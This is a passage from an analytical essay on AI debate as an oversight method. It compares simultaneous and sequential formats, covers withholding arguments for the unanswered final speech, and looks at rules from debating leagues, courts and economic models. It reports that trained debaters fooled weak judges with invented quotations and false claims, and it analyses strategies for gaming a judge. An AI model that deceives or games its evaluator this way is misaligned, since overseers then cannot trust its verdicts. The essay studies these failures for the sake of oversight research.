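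The result reverses when surprise helps the honest side. Suppose the claim is false and the liar has prepared ten excuses, each a true but misleading fact that covers one flaw. The honest critic names one flaw and the liar offers one excuse. If they speak simultaneously, the liar must choose his excuse before hearing which flaw the critic names, so it may not cover that flaw.

| | Honest side wins with random order | Honest side wins with simultaneous speeches |
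|---|---|---|
| Honest debater must match the liar's flaw with a fix | 50% | 10% |
| Liar must match the honest critic's flaw with an excuse | 50% | 90% |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge is right 50% of the time in both formats. An average over many questions, like the one in the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, could therefore hide both effects. To detect them, an experimenter must compare the formats separately for debates where the honest side defends a claim and debates where it attacks one.

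### Two arguments about five facts

The flaw-and-fix example assumes a simple judge. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein asked which debate procedure produces the fewest errors if the judge can use any rule for deciding who won. In their model, a listener acts as judge and must choose between two outcomes. Each of five aspects of the world favours one of the outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the listener knows none of them and has time for only two arguments. An argument truthfully reveals one aspect that favours the speaker's side.

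There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of aspects. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that leads the listener to the wrong outcome in the fewest of them:

| Procedure | Best rule for the listener | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives both arguments | The speaker wins with two aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or with 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Simultaneous, one argument each | Debater 2 wins if its aspect is next to debater 1's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |
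| Sequential, one argument each | Debater 2 wins if it gives one of the replies that the rule lists for debater 1's argument | 3 |

The simultaneous procedure does worst, even worse than hearing only one side. All of its errors come from cases where each debater has to guess which aspect the other will argue. Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour debater 1, who should therefore win, and aspects 3 and 5 favour debater 2. If debater 1 argues 1, it wins if debater 2 argues 3 but loses if debater 2 argues 5. If debater 1 argues 2, the results are reversed. The wrong side therefore wins half the time. Ten of the 32 ways the aspects can favour the two debaters work like this, which makes five errors on average.

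In the sequential procedure, debater 2 hears the argument before replying, so the listener can demand a particular answer:

| Debater 1 argues | Replies that win for debater 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

This rule fails in only three cases. Debater 1 wrongly wins when it has only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when it has aspects 1, 3 and 5.

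The rule makes sense even though all five aspects matter equally and are independent of one another, because a reply also carries information about the replies the debater didn't give. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener learns that aspect 3 favours debater 2 and can infer that aspect 2 does not, since debater 2 would have used it. In one equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein work out, debater 1 then has a 75% chance of being right. The chance is 20% if debater 2 answers with aspect 2 instead, although the listener has still heard one argument from each side.

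People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent presents evidence that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When another group of 62 students read the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, 78% chose Brussels. The distance between two cities is irrelevant to the claim, but Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering Bangkok with anything but Manila sounds like an admission that education got worse in Manila too.

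When debaters speak simultaneously, the listener loses both the reply and the information in the choice of reply. A debater who presents evidence about Cairo without knowing that the opponent will present evidence about Bangkok may also have excellent evidence about Manila, so the listener cannot infer from the choice of Cairo that the debater lacks good evidence about Manila.

Speaking in turn has this advantage only if the listener follows the right rule. Glazer and Rubinstein doubt that people would use a rule as intricate as the one with three errors. A rule that is easy to state, such as answering a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city and any other city with another from outside the region, produces seven errors, more than the best simultaneous rule does. Nobody knows what rule a language model follows when it judges a debate, so the ranking of three, four and five errors may not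 hold for such a judge. Glazer and Rubinstein say they did not set out to provide a general theory of debates.

They also describe a sequential procedure that makes no errors, if debaters can do more than reveal aspects in their own favour. Debater 1 lists three aspects it claims are in its favour, and debater 2 wins by proving that one of them is not. The listener checks at most one fact. This works because debater 2 sees the list before choosing what to attack. If the two spoke at once, debater 2 might disprove something debater 1 never claimed.

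Simultaneous speaking does better in other economic models. In Bayesian persuasion, each party designs a test and must let the decision-maker see the result, whatever it is. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) describes a result by Li and Norman that parties who move in sequence cannot produce a more informative outcome than parties who move simultaneously. When the world has only two possible states, the sequential outcome is strictly less informative. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves a similar result for parties with opposed interests. If moving in some order always leads them to reveal everything, so does moving simultaneously. But in some cases moving simultaneously always leads them to reveal everything, while no order of moves always does. One likely reason is that a party who moves early may withhold information if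 revealing it would provoke a later party to reveal more.

The two sets of results differ because they rest on different assumptions about time and knowledge. In the persuasion models, parties can reveal as much as they like, and they commit to a test before they know its result. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters already know the facts and choose the ones that suit them, but they have room for only one or two. AI debates, with limits of 100 to 200 words per speech, are closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's model. I expect the persuasion results to become more relevant as speeches get long enough to cover everything that matters.

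### What the lost replies are worth

If debaters gain little from answering each other, removing a reply to make the format simultaneous loses little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. Their debates had two simultaneous rounds, an opening and then one reply from each debater. They compared these debates with "double consultancy", in which two speakers also argue for opposing answers and the judge reads both cases together, but neither speaker sees what the other has said.

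Double consultancy closed most of the gap in judge accuracy between debate and hearing a single speaker, so most of debate's benefit seems to come from presenting both cases side by side, and less of it from the replies. The comparison is imperfect because the speakers in double consultancy had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, while the debaters had trained to win debates. Judges became about four percentage points more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement as the consultants became more persuasive.

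Other evidence on whether replies help is mixed. Judges did about as well without the later rounds in Kenton's 2024 experiments and in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. If Kenton's debates were simultaneous, as in the team's main runs, the one-round version contained no replies. But in the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, replies mattered more when the judge was weaker. With a weaker judge, the solver learned more quickly to win votes with wrong answers, and an extra round of debate compensated for this.

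### Why experimenters choose it

Carro and colleagues adopted simultaneous speaking in 2026 to avoid favouring the second debater. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* used it for the opposite reason, to avoid a possible "first-mover advantage". Simultaneous speaking addresses both concerns because neither debater goes first.

That study also used the symmetry to test whether the models were overconfident. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. When two copies of the same model debate in a symmetric format, their estimates should average 50%. The actual average rose from 64% after the opening speeches to 75% after the final ones. In a sequential debate, the second debater might have had good reason to be confident, so the researchers would have needed to know the size of its advantage before calling it overconfident.

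Other teams seem to have adopted the format from Khan's team. Kenton's team based its 2024 set-up on Khan's wherever possible, and Arnesen's team used a structure similar to Khan's. Simultaneous speaking also let Khan's team show the judge the speeches in both orders.

Simultaneous speaking doesn't suit every task. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton's team, Bob criticises Alice's solution to a mathematics problem. He can't point to a mistake in a solution he hasn't seen, so the critique has to come second. If they spoke simultaneously, Bob would have to write his own solution instead, and the judge would have to compare two answers that nobody had checked.

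## Do debaters gain by saving arguments for the final round?

In a sequential debate, Bob can gain by saving an argument for the end, because his last speech is the only one that goes unanswered. Alice gains little or nothing by waiting, since Bob can still reply to her last speech, A3. In a simultaneous debate, both final speeches go unanswered, so Alice has the same reason to wait as Bob.

Withholding means saving an argument until the opponent can no longer answer it. It helps most with arguments that sound convincing but have a good answer. It isn't clear whether AI debaters withhold arguments. Arnesen's and Kenton's teams have trained models to win debates, but neither team's main results show when a debater first used each argument.

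### What an argument gains by waiting

Suppose an argument adds 1 to a debater's case if nobody answers it and r once the opponent has answered it. If the debater knows which round is the last, saving the argument for an unanswered speech gains 1 − r. With invented values of r, the gains are:

| Argument | Value once answered (r) | Gain from waiting: Alice, sequential | Gain from waiting: Bob, sequential | Gain from waiting: either debater, simultaneous |
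|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily refuted | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sound | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The easily refuted argument gains eight times as much from waiting as the sound one. A false claim may gain even more. The exaggerated claim in an earlier example gained the debater 20 points if it stood and lost 40 if someone exposed it. On this scale r is −2, so saving the claim gains 3 if the opponent would be sure to expose it when given a chance to reply.

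Unless Bob can answer everything in A3, Alice gains by saving arguments for it. If she raises five new points there and he has room to answer only two, she benefits from having saved the other three.

The table also assumes that both arguments impress the judge equally when nobody answers them. A judge can often spot a bad argument without help, which limits how much a debater can gain by withholding it. If an argument is worth v unanswered and keeps a share r of that value after a reply, saving it for the final round gains the debater v(1 − r). An obviously bad argument with v = 0.1 and r = 0.2 gains only 0.08, slightly less than the sound argument in the table.

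### If both debaters wait

Suppose that in a simultaneous debate the honest debater has one sound argument and the dishonest debater has one easily refuted argument, with the values in the table. Each can use its argument early, when the opponent can answer it, or in the final round. The honest debater's lead is then:

| | Dishonest debater speaks early | Dishonest debater waits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks early | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
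| Honest debater waits | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Each debater does better by waiting, whatever the opponent does. If both wait, the honest side's lead falls from 0.7 to 0, and the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. The first two of the three rounds then add nothing, so the debate is effectively one round long. Adding more rounds would not help, because the debaters would wait through those too.

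In a sequential debate, only Bob can use this strategy. If the honest debater speaks second, it saves its argument and leads by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it speaks first, the dishonest debater saves the weak argument and leads by 0.1. With a random order, the honest debater leads by 0.35 on average, compared with zero in a simultaneous debate. A judge who picks whichever side is ahead, and tosses a coin when they are level, would be right half the time in both formats. But a judge who reports a degree of confidence would give a better signal on average in the sequential debate.

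Simultaneous speaking does worse here because it guarantees the dishonest debater an unanswered speech. In a sequential debate with random order, that debater gets one only half the time.

### Reasons to speak early

Waiting also has drawbacks, the simplest of which is limited space. Suppose a debater has six arguments, each worth 1 unanswered, and room for two per speech over three rounds. Once answered, the arguments are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The debater can save only two for the last speech, where they will go unanswered. Saving the two weakest gives a total of 4.9, while saving the two strongest gives 3.7. A word limit therefore reduces how much a debater can withhold, but it also gives the debater a reason to fill the last speech with the arguments that lose the most value when answered.

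A debater who waits also gives up the chance to frame the dispute early and has less time to defend a point. In a simultaneous debate, Alice can raise an argument in round one, read Bob's answer in round two and show in round three why his answer fails. The judge may trust an argument that has survived an attack more than an untested one, in which case r is above 1 and waiting loses value. Sound arguments gain most from being raised early, because bad arguments are hard to defend. In a sequential debate, Bob has the last word even on points he makes in B1, so he needs to save an argument only if he couldn't defend it against Alice's reply.

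If these drawbacks add up to c, waiting helps only when 1 − r is greater than c. With c = 0.3, the debater should use the sound argument early and still save the easily refuted one. Good arguments are the first that debaters stop saving, so the new arguments in the final round are worse on average than they would be if waiting had no drawbacks.

A judge who understands this could treat a late argument as a sign of weakness. Suppose arguments worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 after the opponent replies are equally common, and debaters save all of them for the final round. A judge who can't tell them apart might give each one the average value, about 0.53. A debater with a 0.9 argument then does better by using it early. The remaining late arguments average 0.35, so the judge lowers their value to that, and debaters start using the 0.5 arguments early as well. Only the 0.2 arguments still arrive late.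 The judge now values them at 0.2, so debaters gain nothing by saving them.

This works only if the judge can tell a withheld argument from a reply that had to come late. Bob can't answer A3 before B3. An honest debater who has to hear a flaw before suggesting a fix may also have to wait until the last round to suggest it. A judge who distrusted everything new in a final speech would penalise these replies along with withheld arguments. AI judges may not distrust late speeches, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour the last speaker in the debates that Liu and colleagues gave them.

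### Holding back in economic models

Economists and political scientists have studied the related question of when speakers withhold an argument altogether. *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008) compared three sets of rules, under which speakers talked simultaneously, took turns until neither wanted to continue, or took turns with a fixed last speaker.

They tested the first two in a laboratory with 165 people, mostly students, over 20 rounds. In each round, one person was a listener whose correct number was equally likely to be 0 or 10, and nobody knew which it was. One speaker wanted the listener to choose 0 and the other wanted 10. Each could send an argument or stay silent. An argument that matched the listener's number revealed it, and any other argument was unpersuasive. The listener then chose a whole number from 0 to 10, and everyone received 100 tokens minus the square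 of the distance between that choice and their own preferred number.

In one version of the game, the listener couldn't tell which speaker had sent an unpersuasive argument and so learned nothing from it. A listener who learns nothing does best to choose 5, which gives both speakers 75 tokens. If both speakers argue, the listener always learns the right number, and each speaker gets 100 or 0. The average payoffs for a speaker are:

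| | Opponent argues | Opponent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker argues | 50 | 87.5 |
| Speaker stays silent | 37.5 | 75 |

When the two debaters speak simultaneously, each does better by arguing, whether or not the other argues, although both would earn more if both stayed silent. When they take turns with no fixed end, the opponent answers if the first argument fails to persuade the listener, and the listener learns the right number anyway. The debater who argues first then averages 50 tokens instead of 75, so the theory predicts that nobody will argue.

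The participants moved in that direction. They argued 67% of the time under simultaneous speech, while first speakers under open-ended turns argued 35% of the time. The rate for those first speakers fell from 51% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. By then, listeners had received enough information to identify their number in 66% of simultaneous debates but only 43% of open-ended ones, even though the open-ended rules gave speakers more chances to respond. Some participants stayed silent out of fairness, including one who wrote that they had given up 25 extra tokens by doing so.

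The difference between the rules disappeared when listeners could learn from an unpersuasive argument. Speakers then made arguments about a third of the time under either rule, because the listener could learn everything from one argument.

The result shows that a possible reply can stop a speaker from making an argument, but the predicted silence depends on the payoff formula. Squaring the distance makes speakers averse to risk, so both prefer a certain 75 to an even chance of 100 or 0. AI debaters usually compete for a fixed total reward, in which case they cannot both gain from silence. If the payoff were instead 100 minus ten times the distance, the two speakers' payoffs would always add up to 100. Each speaker would then average 50 whether they stayed silent or started an open-ended exchange, so the possible reply would no longer be a reason to stay silent.

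Dickson and colleagues did not test the fixed-end rule, which is closest to a sequential AI debate. Their theory predicts three possible outcomes under this rule: both speakers argue, neither does, or only the last one does. In the third case, the first speaker doesn't know which side the last speaker is on, and may stay silent hoping that the last speaker agrees and will make the same argument. This reason for silence doesn't apply to Alice, because she knows that Bob will defend the other answer.

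Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, studied experts who all know the same facts and decide how many to reveal. The decision-maker always benefits from hearing more, and the result depends only on the largest disclosure. In one example there are five levels of disclosure, with these preferences:

| | Best | | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
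| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

If the experts disclose simultaneously, the decision-maker learns everything, although both experts rank full disclosure fourth out of five. No lower level of disclosure is stable, because at each one an expert would rather reveal the next level. Expert 1 prefers level 2 to level 1 and level 4 to level 3, and Expert 2 prefers level 3 to level 2 and level 5 to level 4.

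If Expert 1 speaks first, disclosure stops at level 1. Expert 1 would like to reveal level 2 but holds back, because Expert 2 would respond by revealing level 3, which Expert 1 likes least. If Expert 2 speaks first, disclosure stops at level 2.

The decision-maker can still learn everything by consulting the experts in turn, but needs more control over the process. One method is to ask Expert 1, then Expert 2, then Expert 1 again, while promising to stop if Expert 2 reveals level 3. If Expert 1 starts with anything up to level 3, Expert 2 can end the process at level 3. Expert 1 is therefore better off starting with level 4, and Expert 2 then reveals level 5. Hu and Sobel prove that when disclosures form a single scale and the experts have strict preferences, taking turns never does better than simultaneous disclosure. A decision-maker can match the simultaneous result by choosing the order,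 returning to experts and committing to a stopping rule. With several separate issues, or experts who are indifferent between some disclosures, either format can do better.

The experts in this example don't have opposed interests. If two experts did, and neither was indifferent between any two levels, they would reveal everything between them in either format. Each could force full disclosure by revealing everything, so neither would accept a result it liked less, and any other result would be worse for one of them. So opposed interests alone don't lead experts to withhold facts. In an AI debate, the incentive to withhold comes from conditions that this model leaves out, such as rebuttals that weaken an argument and speeches too short to hold every fact.

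The economists' simultaneous game also has only one round. In an AI debate with three simultaneous rounds, the opponent can respond to A1 in B2, so an argument made before the final round can still provoke a reply. A debater that feared the reply would have the same reason as Expert 1 to hold the argument back, but only until the final round.

*Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate* (Hafer and Landa, 2015) considers debates before majority votes. A key condition for speakers to reveal everything without delay is that they can restart the debate before every vote. This is consistent with the illustration above, in which a debater gains by waiting because the opponent cannot reopen the debate.

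### Evidence from AI debaters

Experiments with prompted models give little evidence about whether debaters gain by saving arguments for the final round. These models were not trained to win debates, so they had not learned through training whether holding arguments back wins more often. A model may put its best arguments first simply because people usually write that way.

In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges did about as well with one round as with three. This could be because both debaters saved everything that mattered for the last round, because they made all their main points in the first round and then repeated them, or because the judge ignored rebuttals, and comparing the number of rounds can't show which. The team also warned that the result might change if models learned through training to use the extra rounds to rebut their opponents.

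Arnesen and colleagues' training method could in principle teach a debater to save arguments for later. At each turn, their software generated two speeches for the debater it was training and continued the debate from both. It scored each speech by how confident the judge was in that debater's answer at the end of the debate. An opening speech could therefore score well because of the arguments it left for later. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only learned to imitate transcripts.

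Judges were just as accurate when the researchers removed the second of two rounds. As with Kenton's result, this doesn't show whether the debaters withheld anything. But after training, the model quoted almost twice as many words from the story. If it was learning to hide evidence from its opponent, it wasn't doing so by using less evidence overall.

It is hard to tell whether a debater has deliberately held an argument back, as a transcript reproduced by Arnesen and colleagues shows. Two copies of the trained model argue about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. Debater B says the family wants to make money and opens with a quotation about a hundred million dollars. In the final speech, B adds Grampa's complaint that "'23 models" of their vehicle were never any good, and claims this shows dissatisfaction with an investment. The complaint is weak evidence of a profit motive,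 but Debater A has no turn left to point that out. However, the published transcript is abridged, so B may have used the quotation earlier. Even if the quotation was new, B may have used it because better evidence had run out, not because B had saved it for the end.

The researchers compared evidence across speeches for their consultants, which argued without an opponent. After training, 98% of the material that a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Consultants face no rebuttal, so they have no reason to save evidence for later. A much lower figure for trained debaters would suggest that having an opponent made them spread out their evidence, although they might also need new quotations to answer the other side.

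In the AB format of the reinforcement-learning experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026, Bob critiques Alice's solution and she can't reply. The critique is his only speech, so he can't save an argument for later, but he can use one that a reply would refute. The researchers deliberately weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob came to rely mainly on what they call "audacious bluffs", inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem.

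Giving Alice a rebuttal helped this judge, which fits the idea that bluffs work less well when someone can answer them. But Bob's critiques stayed much the same, so the lack of a reply can't have been his only reason for bluffing. When Alice's solution is correct, Bob has no sound objection. If the judge would vote for Alice after he concedes, he does better by bluffing, even if the bluff works only one time in ten.

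Alice's rebuttal then went unanswered, and she filled it with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The researchers don't describe her as saving mathematical steps for it. She had little reason to, because they limited her rebuttal to 150 words and put no limit on her solution. A judge who found a gap in the solution might also decide against her regardless of what she added later.

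With the stronger judge, Bob mostly complained about ambiguous wording or pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and the extra rebuttal brought no improvement. Bob therefore used the final speech differently depending on what the judge would believe. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which a trained critic learned to exploit its judge with spurious objections.

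### How to measure withholding

To establish that debaters gain by saving arguments for the final round, an experimenter would have to show that a debater could have used an argument earlier and that waiting made it more persuasive. Counting new arguments in the final round would not be enough, because debaters may think of them late or need them to answer their opponents.

In sequential debates, Bob can answer Alice's final speech (A3), but his own (B3) goes unanswered. If training teaches debaters to save arguments for the final round, new arguments should become more common in B3 than in A3 as training continues. In simultaneous debates, they should become more common in both final speeches, since neither is answered. The count should exclude direct replies, because Bob has one more speech to answer than Alice. If 20% of A3 speeches and 30% of B3 speeches contained a new argument that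 wasn't a reply, an experiment would need about 300 speeches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Before the debate starts, the experimenter could ask a copy of the debater to list every argument it can find, which would show whether a late argument was available earlier. Many debaters also reason privately before they speak. If an argument appears in the private reasoning for round one but not in a speech until round three, the debater probably held it back, though a word limit may have kept it out of the earlier speeches. Reading comprehension tasks make the comparison easier because software can match quotations exactly.

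The experimenter could then measure r directly by moving an argument that first appeared in a final speech to the first round, letting the opponent answer it and asking the judge to decide again. The drop in the judge's confidence in the debater's answer from the original debate estimates what the debater gained by waiting. Measuring r separately for correct and incorrect answers would show whether withholding arguments mainly helps the side that is wrong, as the illustration suggests, or helps both sides about equally.

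## Which rules keep late arguments from deciding the debate?

Every debate has a last speech, so no rule can let both sides answer everything. A rule can still limit what the last speech may contain, hide which speech is last, or give the opponent another turn. Protocols in which the judge checks the disputed claim directly give the strongest guarantees, but they work only for arguments that divide into steps a person can check.

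### Banning new arguments

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format, in which eight people speak in turn. The last, the Opposition Whip, sums up for the side opposing the motion. The WUDC judging manual (2023) forbids new arguments in this speech because nobody can respond to it. The seventh speaker, the Government Whip, may raise new material, but judges should give it limited weight. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, give a stricter list of speakers' duties, which bars both whips from making new arguments.

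The ban matters more because WUDC also tells judges not to rebut arguments on a team's behalf. Judges may give little weight to an implausible claim that nobody has answered, but they can't disregard it. Without the ban, a weak argument in the last speech would keep some weight even if every judge saw the flaw.

NCFCA, a US debate league, bans new arguments in all rebuttal speeches, which close a debate, so that the opposing team has a chance to respond to every argument. In a three-round AI debate, a similar rule would require debaters to present their arguments by round two and use round three only for replies.

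A ban on new arguments would still leave the final replies unanswered, and those replies can be false. In the training experiments by Kenton's team, Bob invented quotations in his replies to Alice, and such a ban would have allowed them.

### When is an answer a new argument?

WUDC counts entirely new reasons, predictions and moral claims as new arguments. The whips may still rebut the other side, defend or explain their own side's earlier arguments, and give new examples.

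Suppose Bob speaks last in the vacation debate, and Alice has just objected that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If he replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, he is rebutting her. If he says that every hotel in Alaska is full, he is making a new argument. But he might reply that the traveller needs a passport for Alaska too, because the route runs through Canada. This answers Alice's objection and also raises a problem with Alaska that she can no longer address.

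In cases like this, judges at the championship consider whether the claim raises a new issue, or a new way to win an existing one, when the other side has little or no chance to respond.

Appeal courts face the same difficulty. The side that appeals speaks both first and last, like Alice in the ABA format, because it files an opening brief and then a reply to the other side's response. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Lance Wade Elliott* (2025), Elliott challenged an order to pay $1,600 to a man who had witnessed Elliott's attack on other people but was not physically injured. Elliott had not objected at sentencing, so on appeal he had to show "plain error", a demanding standard. He argued plain error only in his reply, after the government's response pointed out that his opening brief had not.

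The court refused to consider Elliott's argument, even though it answered something the government had just said. He had needed the argument from the start, and the government had no further chance to respond. The court contrasted his appeal with an earlier one in which the defendant could turn to plain error in his reply because his opening brief had at least argued that he had objected in time.

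AI debates could use a similar test. In its first speech, each debater would have to present everything its answer depends on, and it could use later speeches only to defend that case or attack the other one. This is easier to apply than a test of novelty, but a debater with 200 words may not have room for all of this.

The ban can also preserve a mistake. The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that the payment order could be an error and upheld it anyway. Courts have reasons to accept this risk, including the need to finish cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois has noted that withholding arguments until a reply brief wastes judges' time. Ignoring a true argument because it came late is harder to justify in an AI debate, which exists to find the right answer.

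### Who enforces the ban?

NCFCA's *New Arguments in Rebuttals* lets speakers complain that an argument came too late. Nobody can complain about the final speech, so the judge has to check it for new arguments. A judge can often tell that an argument is new by comparing it with the earlier speeches, without knowing whether it is true. But the argument may still sway a judge who tries to ignore it. A separate model could delete new arguments before the judge sees the transcript, although debaters might then learn to disguise them.

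One way to disguise a late argument is to mention it early without developing it. Bob could refer to "practical problems with Alaska" in round one, then describe the full hotels in his last speech as if he were explaining that earlier point. Alice can't do much to rebut the vague version.

At the championship, judges ignore a late argument but don't otherwise penalise the team, so a debater who tries one risks only the time it takes. In the earlier illustration, an argument adds 1 to a debater's case if it goes unanswered and r if the opponent answers it. If the judge fails to catch a new late argument with probability m, saving the argument adds m on average, while using it early adds r. Waiting is therefore better when m is greater than r. To remove the incentive to wait, the judge must catch at least 80% of late arguments that are easily refuted (r = 0.2), but at least 10% is enough for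 sound ones (r = 0.9).

A false claim that would damage the debater's case if exposed has a negative r, so the debater benefits from trying it late whenever the judge might miss it. A penalty for getting caught could deter this. If the penalty is as large as the gain from success, the late claim helps the debater on average only when the judge misses it more than half the time.

But a penalty also hurts honest debaters when the judge mistakes a necessary answer for a new argument. NCFCA warns that most apparent abuse in rebuttals comes from inexperience, misunderstandings or poor organisation, not from an attempt to ambush the other side.

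### Giving the opponent another turn

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a court can let the other side answer a late argument in an extra brief, called a sur-reply, instead of just accepting or ignoring the argument. In an AI debate, the judge could give Alice an extra speech whenever Bob's last speech contained something new. Her extra speech would go unanswered, so the rule should limit it to the new argument.

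In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, giving Alice an unanswered rebuttal raised validation accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level seen with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Alice had this extra turn in every debate, whether or not Bob had raised anything new.

If either debater could demand another turn without penalty, the losing one would always do so and the debate would never end. Whether a score penalty for the extra turn discourages late arguments depends on which debater receives it. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and a debater saves an easily refuted argument for the end. Once answered, the argument leaves that debater 0.2 ahead, whether it was raised early or late. If the opponent is penalized for taking a turn to answer it, the lead grows to 0.5, so waiting is still the better strategy. If the debater who raised the late argument is penalized instead,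 waiting leaves that debater 0.1 behind. But then the opponent has a reason to call every awkward reply a new argument, and the judge again has to decide which replies are new arguments.

A right to reopen the debate can also work even if nobody uses it. In an example by Hafer and Landa, a legislature chooses between tax rates of 18%, 25% and 38%. It votes first on 18% against 38%, then on the winner against 25%. Libby wants a high rate and Rich wants a low one. One remaining argument could move the majority in either direction. Without that argument, 38% would win the first vote and 25% would win the second.

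If the only debate comes before the first vote, Libby and Rich both stay silent, because each prefers a guaranteed 25% to a gamble between the extremes. If debate can restart before the second vote, Libby would use the argument then, because 18% would already be eliminated and she would have little to lose. Rich expects this, so he makes the argument before the first vote, while it could still help 18%. The voters therefore hear it before either vote, without needing the second debate.

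Hafer and Landa prove that, with more than two alternatives, a right to restart the debate before every vote guarantees an equilibrium in which speakers reveal everything relevant before the first vote, though other equilibria may exist. The model assumes that voting is by majority, that listeners draw the correct conclusion from each argument, and that speakers can make as many arguments as they like.

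With only two alternatives, the speakers reveal everything that could change the outcome, even if the debate cannot restart. Most AI debates have two answers, so the theorem gives no direct reason to add a right to reopen the debate. It would be more relevant if several answers competed in a series of pairwise votes before a panel of judges. Like Hu and Sobel's model, this one leaves out limits on speech length and rebuttals that weaken an argument.

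### Hiding the end of the debate

A debater can save an argument for the last round only if it knows which round that is. Suppose the debaters are in the first round of a simultaneous debate, and a second and final round will follow with probability c. An argument used now is worth 1 if the debate ends and r if it continues, so its average value is 1 − c + cr. An argument saved for the second round is worth 1 if that round takes place and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of c. Waiting therefore pays when

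c > 1/(2 − r).

| Argument | Value once answered (r) | Waiting pays if the chance of a second round is above |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 91% |
| Easily refuted | 0.2 | 56% |
| Exaggerated claim that the opponent would expose | −2 | 25% |

The uncertainty discourages debaters from withholding sound arguments much more than false ones.

The rule is weak because everyone knows that the second round, if it comes, is the last. Suppose instead that every round has the same chance c of being followed by another. An argument is then worth V = 1 − c + cr in whichever round the debater uses it. A debater who waits one round gets V only if the debate continues, so waiting is worth cV on average. This is less than V as long as V is positive, so waiting never helps.

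If V is negative, the debater does best to drop the argument. For the exaggerated claim, V is 1 − 3c, which is negative when c is more than one third, so the debater then does best not to make the claim at any point in the debate.

In practice a debate needs a maximum length, which gives debaters a reason to save easily refuted arguments for the last permitted round. With c = 0.8, such an argument is worth 0.36 in an ordinary round and 1 in the last permitted one. The debate has a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round, so a debater who waits from the start has a 0.41 chance of reaching the last permitted round if the cap is five rounds, and a 0.33 chance if it is six. The debater would therefore wait if the cap were five, but would use the argument immediately if it were six or more, because the chance of reaching the last round would be below 0.36.

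Random endings also cut many debates short, so an honest debater may never get to answer an objection. If c is two thirds and there is no cap, debates last three rounds on average, but a third end after one round and more than half end before the third. A debater with plenty of weak arguments can also evade the rule by making a new one in every speech, so that one is always unanswered when the debate stops.

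Simply not telling the debaters about a fixed number of rounds would be less effective, because they could learn the number during training.

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to stop and lost 0.05 from their score each time they continued the debate. The researchers introduced this penalty to test how well debate works when judges have limited time and attention, and they note that it also gives debaters a reason to argue efficiently. It might discourage debaters from withholding arguments, but only as a side effect.

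Letting the judge decide when the debate ends has an advantage over ending it at random, because the judge can continue the debate to ask the opponent about anything new in the latest speech. A debater who saves an argument for later risks the judge stopping before hearing it. But a debater who makes the matter look settled may be able to choose when the debate ends. The judge can stop only after debater B has spoken, so B also gets the last word in any debate that goes beyond the opening statements.

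### Drawing lots for the last word

If a coin flip decides who speaks last, the advantage should even out over many debates in training. But one debater still has the advantage in each debate, so the coin flip doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict.

Running the debate in both orders and averaging the judge's confidence works better than running it once in a random order, but it requires two debates. In the earlier illustration with one sound and one easily refuted argument, the honest side wins half the time with a single debate in a random order, and every time with averaging, because its average lead across the two orders is 0.35. As with swapping the reading order, this works only if the judge reports a degree of confidence.

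Another option is to flip the coin again before each round, so that nobody knows who will speak last until the final round begins. A debater who saves an argument for the final round then gets to make it unanswered half the time. For the easily refuted argument, this reduces the gain from waiting from 0.8 to 0.4, but Alice now has the same incentive to wait as Bob.

### Settling one claim at a time

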